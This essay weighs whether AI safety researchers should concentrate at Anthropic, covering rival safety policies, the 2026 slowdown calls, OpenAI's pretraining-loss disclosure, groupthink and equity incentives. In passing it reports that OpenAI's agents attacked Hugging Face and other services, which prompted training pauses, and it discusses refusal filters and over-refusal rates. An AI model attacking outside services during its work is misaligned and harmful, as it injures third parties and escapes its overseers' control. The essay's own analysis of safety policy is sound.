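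An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying the company bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Curi's sources said executives were also responding to public anger about AI and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. Even if the researchers deserve much of the credit, their power comes mostly from being hard to replace. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of those researchers build more capable models, and an ordinary safety researcher doesn't have the same leverage.

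These cases suggest that people can reach a critical mass without sharing an employer, at least when they want to make a public demand. Outsiders have a harder time changing how a company trains a model, and companies can restrict even contact between researchers. Before his dismissal, Balesni was working on commitments by several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. He believes that OpenAI dismissed him and his colleagues for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI says that it agrees with their recommendations and doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. One of those recommendations was to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

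## Have Anthropic's practices changed what other companies do?

If other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, a researcher who joins Anthropic can also reduce the risk from those companies' models. Karnofsky, who has a stake in Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that this could happen in three ways: through work that other companies can adopt, a race to the top, and published evidence.

Rivals are unlikely to adopt a safety measure that makes their models much slower or more expensive, even if it works. In a race to the top, a rival that is losing recruits may develop safety measures that Anthropic hasn't thought of. Governments can act on published evidence even if no competitor changes its practices.

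It is easy to see influence where there is none. AI companies train similar models and hire the same people, so they often arrive at the same practice independently. Good evidence of influence would have four parts:

- Anthropic adopted the practice first.
- Rivals followed soon afterwards.
- They credited Anthropic, or had no other reason to act.
- The practice cost them something.

Cost matters because companies will copy a profitable technique from anyone. A practice can fail this test and still have spread from Anthropic, since companies rarely credit competitors.

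### Safety policies

Anthropic published its RSP in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese company now called Z.ai, promised to publish similar policies.

The order and timing fit well with Anthropic having influenced other companies, but METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea and advised Anthropic. The British government had also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so OpenAI had another reason to write one. Anthropic probably deserves credit for the first full example, and governments for creating the expectation that every large company would have such a policy.

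For almost three years it was hard to tell whether these policies made Anthropic's rivals give up much. Then, in August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The technology site tbreak, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI did so because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework.

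OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold even after the two weeks ended, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system raised the computing cost of the work it covered by about 20%, which OpenAI said it wouldn't pass on to customers. A type of policy that Anthropic published first therefore helped justify an expensive pause at its main rival. But OpenAI might well have paused after the attack without a written policy.

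### Training methods, safety reports and classifiers

Constitutional AI has spread widely, and at least one rival, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has credited Anthropic for it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the model's own judgements of its answers, and cited Anthropic's 2022 paper in the technical report. But feedback from a model is also cheaper than feedback from people.

Karnofsky acknowledges that some people see such methods as commercial innovations rather than safety work. A rival that adopts a method because it improves the product hasn't become more willing to make sacrifices for safety. In that case, Anthropic's contribution was making the method available earlier than someone else would have.

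Anthropic was not the first to publish safety reports with its models. Google researchers proposed "model cards" in 2018, and OpenAI released a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2. Karnofsky hopes most companies will follow OpenAI in publishing a "model spec" that explains how a model should act when its instructions or values conflict.

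Since 2025, laws have made it harder to tell whether a company publishes safety information because of Anthropic's example. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists three state transparency laws that Anthropic supported, in California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI also backed the Illinois bill. If a careless company now publishes more because of these laws, Anthropic deserves some of the credit, but for its lobbying rather than for its example.

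Constitutional Classifiers are closer to what Karnofsky means by exportable work. Researchers write rules about which content is acceptable, such as ordinary chemistry, and which is not, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A language model uses the rules to write thousands of examples of both kinds, and the researchers use those examples to train filters. One checks each request, and another checks the answer as the main model writes it.

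An early version of the method blocked too many harmless requests. Anthropic reported in a 2025 paper that a later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but used about 24% more computing power. Karnofsky says that making such a system cheap enough for other companies takes even more effort than making it work at all.

OpenAI also blocks requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, but it may not have got the idea from Anthropic. OpenAI introduced a monitor for such requests with its o3 model in April 2025, a month before Anthropic released its first model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had already published its research by then, so some influence is possible. But no company wants its chatbot to help a terrorist, and OpenAI's own safety policy also gave it a reason to act.

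### Competition for staff

In his November essay, Amodei says he tries to use recruitment to put pressure on rivals. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He calls the practice "X" and doesn't name any of the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim.

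Mowshowitz likes the idea but says candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

People do seem to prefer working at Anthropic. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. These figures cover engineers in general rather than safety researchers, and they don't show whether people moved for pay, a possible large gain on shares, the quality of Claude or some other reason. If the ratios compare numbers of people rather than rates, they also depend on the companies' sizes. For example, if OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic and everyone were equally likely to switch, three would move to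 Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI.

There is much less evidence that rivals responded by improving safety. When Leike left for Anthropic, OpenAI disbanded the team he had led. Rivals can also offer higher pay instead. The clearest recent change, OpenAI's shift on AI laws in 2026, followed criticism from researchers who still worked there. This suggests that staff who stay and complain can be at least as effective as those who leave.

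The critical-mass argument may even weaken this kind of pressure, because competition for staff only pushes a company to change if it has some chance of winning recruits. Suppose 50 safety-minded people choose Anthropic over a rival each year. If the rival could win back 20 of them by adopting a stricter testing policy, it has a good reason to do so. But if all 50 would go to Anthropic anyway because the other safety researchers are there, the rival gains no recruits by changing.

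### The call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed. The events of the previous two months make this a weaker example of rivals following Anthropic than it may seem at first.

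| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face and four other services |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies call for tools to pace AI development |
| 18 August | OpenAI gives details of its two-week training pause |
| By 2 September | Anthropic reveals a training pause of its own |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns in public |
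| By 10 September | OpenAI calls for shared standards on when to slow or stop |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis agree |

OpenAI moved first, announcing in an August newsletter headed "When progress requires pacing" that it was slowing some of its most advanced training runs. The Next Web reported that Anthropic held at the time that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as the second leading company to reveal a pause. Just before Amodei's essay, OpenAI also said in a policy statement that it would push for global standards on when to slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Altman was therefore agreeing with a position his own company had already stated.

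All of these companies were also reacting to the same events. By September, AI agents were doing much more of the research at OpenAI. The company told Fortune (2026) that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents handled most of it. Amodei's call was itself a response to this kind of acceleration and to the Hugging Face attack.

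Coxon may have done more to change the industry by leaving Anthropic than he could have by staying. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and said they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to PBS. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he quit two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, and that his post had more than 115 million views within about a day. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* linked Amodei's call for a slowdown to this growing pressure.

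Agreeing with Amodei also required little of the other leaders. Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing didn't mean stopping, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Amodei had said much the same. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken OpenAI's staff through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that the companies would struggle to agree on one.

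Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow. A leading company might favor a joint slowdown because it could preserve its lead, while companies that are behind might favor one if they expect the leader to give up more. So even a sincere agreement to slow down wouldn't prove that the companies were following a good example.

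### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), published ten weeks after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. This was a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than a social media post. Pachocki admits that it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but he argues that the industry's need for shared safety measures is more urgent, and links to Amodei's essay at that point.

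The measure is called log-perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To calculate it, researchers take the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms, and reverse the sign. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%.

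Pachocki expects important new capabilities to appear as OpenAI's models reach scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. He proposes that companies agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they can monitor their models better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses the figures for METR to estimate how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Karnofsky wants frontier companies to provide this kind of public evidence, but in this case it came from OpenAI.

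A common limit would be hard to apply, though. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 70 for each. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, the first scores 0.70 per token and the second scores 0.50, which makes the second look much more advanced.

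Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, raised other objections, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026). He argued that companies could game the measure, that it doesn't match a model's full range of abilities, and that it could encourage companies to focus on the later stages of training. Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once.

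Amodei's essay plausibly influenced OpenAI here. It came first, Pachocki cited it, and OpenAI gave something up by publishing the data. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Altman also connected the publication with an agreement the companies had signed at the White House. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its scores too. By 7 December, Anthropic had shared some information about them, so in this case it was following OpenAI.

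On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay on pacing, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also suggested requiring companies to prove they have suitable safeguards as their models cross capability thresholds, much like the original RSP. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch, found their plan less detailed than Amodei's and noted that it gave governments no role. The two companies are clearly responding to each other, but OpenAI may have published within hours more to compete for attention than because Anthropic had persuaded it.

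### The White House accord

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, without waiting for other companies. Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says the accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. This could change some of Anthropic's competitors more than anything else described here. SpaceX, for example, is one of the six and owns xAI, which has a tiny safety staff.

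Anthropic's example may have shown that close outside scrutiny was practical. But companies have strong reasons to stay on good terms with the president, whatever Anthropic does. The best test will be whether they give auditors real access after the deadline, especially if an auditor's findings would delay a release.

### Weaker promises

A leading company can also set a bad example. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its RSP that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework six months later. OpenAI had its own reasons to want the clause, so this is weak evidence of influence. But the evidence that Anthropic caused safety policies to spread also relies mostly on timing, so it would be inconsistent to credit Anthropic for that spread and ignore its possible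 influence here.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* called the promise "a core safety commitment". There is no clear sign that rivals weakened their policies in response, and OpenAI paused some of its training six months later. The change could still make it easier for another company to drop a promise, because critics could no longer point to Anthropic as the company that kept its own.

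### Did Anthropic's founders speed up the race?

A more serious criticism is that Anthropic and its founders have sped up the whole industry. One critic, in an essay on an online forum, called them "moderate accelerationists". The argument begins at OpenAI, where Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to a book by the journalist Karen Hao, some colleagues wanted to scale up models gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer for GPT-3. The founders' work on scaling laws also drew competitors' attention to the benefits of larger models.

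The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same. The critic replies that Google invented the underlying technology, but its leaders wouldn't combine their computing power to train one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Chinese companies didn't get large amounts of money for such models until then either, the critic says. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Anthropic then added another strong competitor. The essay is openly one-sided, and the critic accepts that people outside Amodei's circle also pushed OpenAI to build larger models.

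Karnofsky thinks this kind of criticism misunderstands the race. In his view, too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down, and if Anthropic dropped out, they would welcome a better chance of winning and easier recruiting. He expects that even if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He accepts that the effect would have been larger ten years ago, but doubts that people would have used the extra time well.

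Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because studying the alignment of the models of that period was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable reply if the founders only moved the whole timetable forward, since researchers would have lost some years with weak models but would have just as long to study strong ones. But the success of GPT-3 and ChatGPT also attracted money and competitors, which probably shortened the later, more useful period. Governments could also have used the earlier years to prepare, even if the models weren't yet good enough for safety experiments.

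Events in 2026 have weakened Karnofsky's side of the argument. In July 2025 he said he would have "egg on my face" if everyone secretly wanted to slow down, and that he would be very surprised if this described Musk or Mark Zuckerberg. Fourteen months later Musk publicly supported a slowdown. Newsroom America reports Pachocki's view that AI companies genuinely want to slow down, but that any company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever doesn't. Karnofsky had said this coordination problem didn't exist. These leaders may have changed their minds because AI became more dangerous, or may not mean what they say. But if they are sincere, each company's speed, including Anthropic's, is part of the reason the others don't slow down.

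Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but says it lets Anthropic do more to raise other companies' standards. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt the strategy, since Anthropic could set much the same example from second place while putting less pressure on its rivals to go faster.

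## Does working together in one company distort researchers' judgement?

Much of the case for Anthropic comes from people who work there, and outsiders can't check a lot of it. If working together leads researchers to misjudge their own company or its rivals, concentrating them has a drawback that headcounts and lists of papers wouldn't show, because a large group could do excellent research and still support a bad strategy.

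Carlsmith wrote about this risk in November 2025, just before he joined. He worried that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the field's talent, and listed several possible costs:

- groupthink
- less willingness to criticise Anthropic
- unhealthy status dynamics
- researchers who would be more useful elsewhere
- too much of the field depending on one organisation

He considered these costs real but chose to add to the concentration anyway, which he called "biting the bullet". The job, helping to design Claude's character, suited him better at Anthropic than anywhere else, and he saw some benefit in having colleagues who shared his focus.

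### Agreement among colleagues

People who already agree tend to move further in the same direction when they talk to each other. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change and two other political topics in small groups, each drawn from only one city. Afterwards most of the Boulder groups had become more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, even in their anonymous answers. Members of the same group also disagreed with each other less than before.

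Safety researchers would probably think AI was dangerous wherever they worked. At Anthropic, the opinions most at risk of distortion are those about Anthropic itself, such as the belief that it will put safety first when that is expensive and that its rivals won't. Carlsmith had heard complaints that staff were overconfident about this and that the company's leaders encouraged it. He found the criticism hard to assess from outside and planned to judge it once he had seen the culture up close. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

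A company can also end up with uniform opinions without anyone changing their mind. People who think Anthropic does more harm than good mostly don't apply, and those who come to think so may leave. Some defenders of the company point out that many of its safety researchers had settled views long before they joined. This is a good reason to doubt that their colleagues persuaded them, but it doesn't make the group's opinions any more varied.

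Carlsmith took some precautions. He had already published his main views on AI, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with Anthropic. But he wouldn't promise to resist every change that brought him closer to his colleagues' opinions. This is sensible, since they may know things he doesn't, but if his views shift, neither he nor anyone else can easily tell whether he has learned something or just adapted to the group.

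### Shares in the company

Employees who own shares gain when the company does well commercially. Carlsmith notes that this matters most for people who influence safety decisions, because they can directly affect how the company trades safety against the value of their own shares. He intended to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value.

People could not see Karnofsky as independent even if he left the company, because his family's stake comes from his wife's role as a co-founder. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this when it introduced his interview. His arguments may still be right, and readers can judge them on their merits, but his confidence in the company is not independent evidence.

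Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed its employees' incentives. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. After a listing, they can normally sell on the open market, although most companies make them wait some months first. Someone who sells most of their shares has less to lose if Anthropic slows down, so the listing could eventually make some employees more independent.

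Until employees sell their shares, though, they can see every day how the market reacts to the company's decisions. When Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its pretraining delay, an employee who started the day with $2 million of shares became about $318,000 richer on paper. A longer pause could lower the share price instead, and employees giving their opinion on it would know roughly how much money it had cost them.

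Some employees say money wouldn't sway them. In September, Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He may well mean it, but he will never face such a clear choice. Money is more likely to affect judgement in small ways, for example by making a doubtful argument for releasing a model seem slightly better than it is.

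Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares had vested. He still had shares in OpenAI, but he criticised both companies. Axios points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years, so they had presumably kept their shares.

### What employees can say in public

Even if researchers have good judgement, the public can get a distorted picture of their views when some opinions are easier to publish than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers approve of the company's strategy and 40 don't. If everyone who approves says so but half of the critics keep quiet, outsiders hear from 60 supporters and 20 critics, so support looks like 75% rather than 60%.

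Carlsmith negotiated terms for his public writing before he started at Anthropic. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself. He also agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated about his plans for writing on AI. The terms are fairly generous, but he expected informal pressure and confidential information to restrict him too. He said that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

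Anthropic used to have some employees sign secret agreements not to disparage the company. Carlsmith thinks this was bad, and says Anthropic has stopped using the agreements and no longer enforces the old ones. The stock market listing brings new restrictions, because employees of a listed company can break the law by passing important unpublished information to investors. A researcher who wants to warn the public about an unreleased model may now have to ask a lawyer first. But US law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

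Leaders have the most reason to choose their words carefully. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down what they tell the press but express fear in private. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) gives an example from a television interview in September, when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead said that Coxon's concerns weren't mainly about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately.

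Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also own shares and are bound by confidentiality rules, so spreading safety researchers across companies wouldn't remove these pressures. But 200 people at one company all have reasons to think well of that company. If 50 worked at each of four companies, each group would have reasons to defend a different employer and to notice the faults of the other three.

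### Friends outside the company

Outsiders could correct the mistakes of a like-minded group, but many of the people who know most about AI safety have friends or former colleagues at Anthropic. Some hope to work there, and nonprofits may hope for donations from employees who have become rich.

In a forum debate in early 2025, a campaigner for pausing AI development argued that so many effective altruists worked at Anthropic that the movement no longer scrutinised the company properly. The campaigner also guessed that, at best, one in ten safety researchers who joined an AI company would keep their original aims. The guess was based partly on interviews and historical cases from an earlier project about placing animal advocates in government agencies. Another participant had the impression that well over 10% of the effective altruists who took high-paying jobs in order to donate had kept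 their values, but accepted that an AI company's aims might conflict with a safety researcher's more directly than a bank's would.

By late 2026, Anthropic's own community was criticising it often and in detail. So8res criticised it on LessWrong on 19 November. Ten days later, CA23 (2026) published *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a 38-minute post that readers rated highly. It described the company's strategy as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead for alignment research, and called this "deeply flawed". One section defended Anthropic, saying it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company with a relatively strong safety culture but thought it still inadequate.

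People who share Anthropic's concerns do criticize it publicly. Some may still hold back, and there is no way to count the criticism they don't publish. The response to Carlsmith's essay is ambiguous. One commenter said it read like a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith knew deep down that the job was wrong. By the commenter's count, 16 readers disagreed with the comment and three agreed. This could be a community protecting one of its own, but Carlsmith's essay also drew six votes of disagreement and only three of agreement. Another reader suggested that people objected to the accusation of bad faith rather than to the criticism of Anthropic.

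### The paradox of competitive altruism

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. He worked on training models to use computers, and later led a team that built infrastructure for the company's researchers. He left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which he posted in late November and updated on 1 December. Its web address includes the phrase "the paradox of competitive altruism", which describes the argument well:

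1. Anthropic's employees believe that it is more likely than its competitors to do good with powerful AI.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead therefore seems altruistic.
3. Compromising on safety becomes easier to justify if the alternative is falling behind.
4. This justification depends on competitors being untrustworthy. The better employees think of those competitors, the harder it is to defend their own part in the race.
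5. Employees therefore have a motive, which they may not notice, to keep thinking badly of competitors and to see their safety efforts as strategic moves.

Zarkesh thinks the last step is especially strong for people who see themselves as altruists, because they find it so uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm. He says he didn't appreciate how much motivated reasoning he had been doing until he left. Coxon had described the start of the same argument in his resignation thread, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly", and so feel they must build the technology themselves.

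As evidence, Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also regards OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses as a real "olive branch", because OpenAI had no promise that anyone would do the same. According to 凤凰网, which relays a Business Insider report, he thought Amodei was very dismissive in giving the disclosure only one sentence in his essay. He also recalled describing Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he still worked there.

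He does believe, though, that the company hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He praises its alignment research and its work on regulation, and calls the pretraining delay and its decision to bring in outside evaluators "meaningful unilateral sacrifices".

Some distrust of OpenAI is reasonable whatever motives Anthropic's employees have, because OpenAI has dissolved so many of its safety teams. There are also sound technical objections to using pretraining loss as a shared limit. Zarkesh accepts that it is only a very rough guide to how much harm a model could do, and adds that OpenAI may favour the measure because it would benefit from it. His argument can't settle whether Anthropic's employees are wrong about their rivals, but it gives a reason to expect their mistakes to be biased in one direction. Karnofsky's 2025 prediction that leaders such as Musk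 wouldn't want to slow down fits this pattern, although plenty of people with no stake in Anthropic would have predicted the same.

Zarkesh could be subject to the same bias in reverse. Someone who has given up a good job has a motive to believe that leaving was right, and he says his hundreds of conversations since then have made him more certain of it. Employees could guard against the bias by writing down in advance what a competitor would have to do to earn their trust. If OpenAI then met those conditions and the employees still found a reason to be suspicious, that would be some evidence that they were biased.

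Neither Zarkesh nor Coxon was a safety researcher. Their criticism applies most directly to people who make models more capable, because those people's work depends on the belief that Anthropic should be ahead. A safety researcher can reject that belief and still find the job worthwhile, as Carlsmith does when he says Anthropic's overall effect isn't decisive for him.

### How openly staff disagree

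Employees were unusually frank in response to Coxon's resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Anna Wang, another employee, said that such fears were common among her peers. Even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

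All of this is good evidence that Anthropic's staff can talk openly about the dangers of AI. But belief in those dangers is the company's reason for existing, so saying that AI could kill everyone isn't really dissent at Anthropic. A harder test would be for a serving employee to argue in public that the company should give up its lead, or that OpenAI deserves more trust. Carlsmith came fairly close before he joined, when he wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction, and that a time might come when it should drop out of the race on its own.

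Part of one Anthropic team's job is to look for safety mistakes the company may be making. A member of that team once asked forum readers what the company should do differently. The team member wrote that "Anthropic should just shut down" wouldn't be a very useful answer, because the team had obviously heard it before, and added that they probably wouldn't reply to suggestions for fear of revealing something private. A company that invites criticism on these terms will probably hear more about its methods than about whether it should be competing to develop AI.

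Former staff disagree about how much pressure there is. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left in February 2026, said the safety team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in the future.

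### What a single ally can do

Defenders of concentration can reply that a lone safety researcher at a careless company faces much more pressure to conform than anyone at Anthropic does. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied this kind of pressure by asking groups of seven to nine students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one of the students were secretly working for him, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants, who answered near the end, went along with the group on about 37% of those rounds. People judging the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time.

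A single opponent had hardly any effect on participants' answers. Two opponents led them to err about 14% of the time and three about 32%, but larger majorities made little further difference. When one other person in the group gave the right answer, participants made only a quarter as many errors as when the rest of the group was unanimous against them.

This supports the reply, but it also undermines the critical-mass argument. A researcher who is alone among people who dismiss the risks is in a bad position, but needs only one ally, not 200, to gain most of the protection. By this measure, a second safety researcher at a company like xAI would do far more to keep the first one's judgement independent than another recruit would do for anyone at Anthropic. The finding may also help explain why several Anthropic employees spoke up in September within a day of Coxon's first post.

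Asch's participants were strangers judging something they could plainly see, and they had nothing to lose by being right. Questions about AI risk have less obvious answers, and a manager can affect a researcher's pay and career. One ally may therefore help less in a company than in Asch's experiment, particularly if both researchers have the same manager.

Asch also tested the effect of losing an ally. When the ally switched to the majority's answers halfway through, participants erred almost as often as if they had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room for an appointment instead. A safety researcher whose only like-minded colleague moves to Anthropic may therefore keep some of their independence, especially if the two stay in touch.

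## Where would the next safety researcher do most good?

A researcher choosing a job can't rearrange everyone else, so the choice depends on how much one more person would add in each place. Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, gives the usual rule that people should keep moving until one more person would reduce the risk of catastrophe by the same amount anywhere. Xu was comparing two kinds of research, but the rule works equally well for employers. If the next person would do more good at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, Anthropic has too many safety researchers, however good their work is.

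Nobody can measure these amounts, so people who agree on the rule still give very different advice.

### Eight or nine out of ten

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether the next person should join the most reckless company where they could still be happy and productive. Karnofsky, who has a stake in Anthropic, thought most people shouldn't. Of every ten highly sought-after people who focus on safety, he would send eight or nine to the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two to a company that needs them more. Someone who can't tell which group they belong to could choose at random.

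His two main reasons were that people often do better work among colleagues who share their aims, and that safety should remain an advantage in recruiting. He said it would be "extremely bad" if more than half of the best safety people went to the worst companies, because a company could then lose recruits by being careful.

The recruiting argument would still hold at a lower share than Karnofsky's eight or nine in ten. If 60% of safety-minded recruits chose the most responsible company, it would have a large advantage over each of its rivals. The case for a higher share must therefore rest mostly on the claim that people work better together. Evidence from universities suggests that this benefit largely levels off once a group has a few dozen members.

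Wiblin would first make sure that every company has enough safety researchers to raise concerns and argue for cheap safety measures. The rest could then go wherever they would do their best work, especially work that other companies can use.

With 100 researchers and four companies, Wiblin and Karnofsky could both accept putting 85 people at one company and five at each of the others. They would disagree if five were too few. If each company needed 25, Wiblin's rule would put 75 people at the other three companies, while Karnofsky's would put only 10 to 20 there.

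In Mentat's summary of the March 2026 count, OpenAI had more than half of the safety staff at the four companies and xAI had two or three people, which is far from an 85/5/5/5 split. Karnofsky's advice would send most newcomers to Anthropic, if they consider it the most responsible company, while Wiblin's would send the next few to xAI.

### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

In a short 2024 post, Xu, who worked at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, argued that too many AI safety researchers might be working at Anthropic relative to Google DeepMind. He credited Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, with inspiring the post.

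Google has many talented researchers and owns a lot of computers, so Xu thought it could plausibly build the most capable models. Anthropic rented its computers, and a supplier such as Amazon might one day start a competing project and keep the chips for itself. Safety researchers should therefore want Google DeepMind to have a strong safety team.

Xu also suspected that people were choosing Anthropic partly because its stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for most safety researchers to work, and that they might keep going there even when they would do more good elsewhere. He had heard secondhand that many joined without considering Google DeepMind. Location was no longer a good reason to overlook Google DeepMind, because it had recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area.

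He conceded that safety researchers at Google DeepMind face more politics and bureaucracy, and might get less done. But he thought this mattered most if their impact came mainly from the research itself, which he considered possible but not very plausible.

One commenter disagreed with him on that point and expected research output to matter more than influence. Gathering strong researchers in one place might have compounding returns, because they can learn from each other and exchange feedback. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gave its safety teams much more computing power per researcher. If so, that could be a better reason to join than the number of colleagues, because a researcher benefits from extra computing power whatever the size of the group.

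The same commenter doubted that Google DeepMind was the better choice even for someone who wanted influence, because it is larger and more bureaucratic and so harder to change. Another thought its culture was beyond repair, while Anthropic might become the "one actually good" frontier company. That commenter would have reconsidered if an insider had explained how company decision-making can be a sham and why Google DeepMind was fixable anyway. But confidentiality and office politics probably prevent employees from saying anything convincing in public, so outsiders can't easily test this view.

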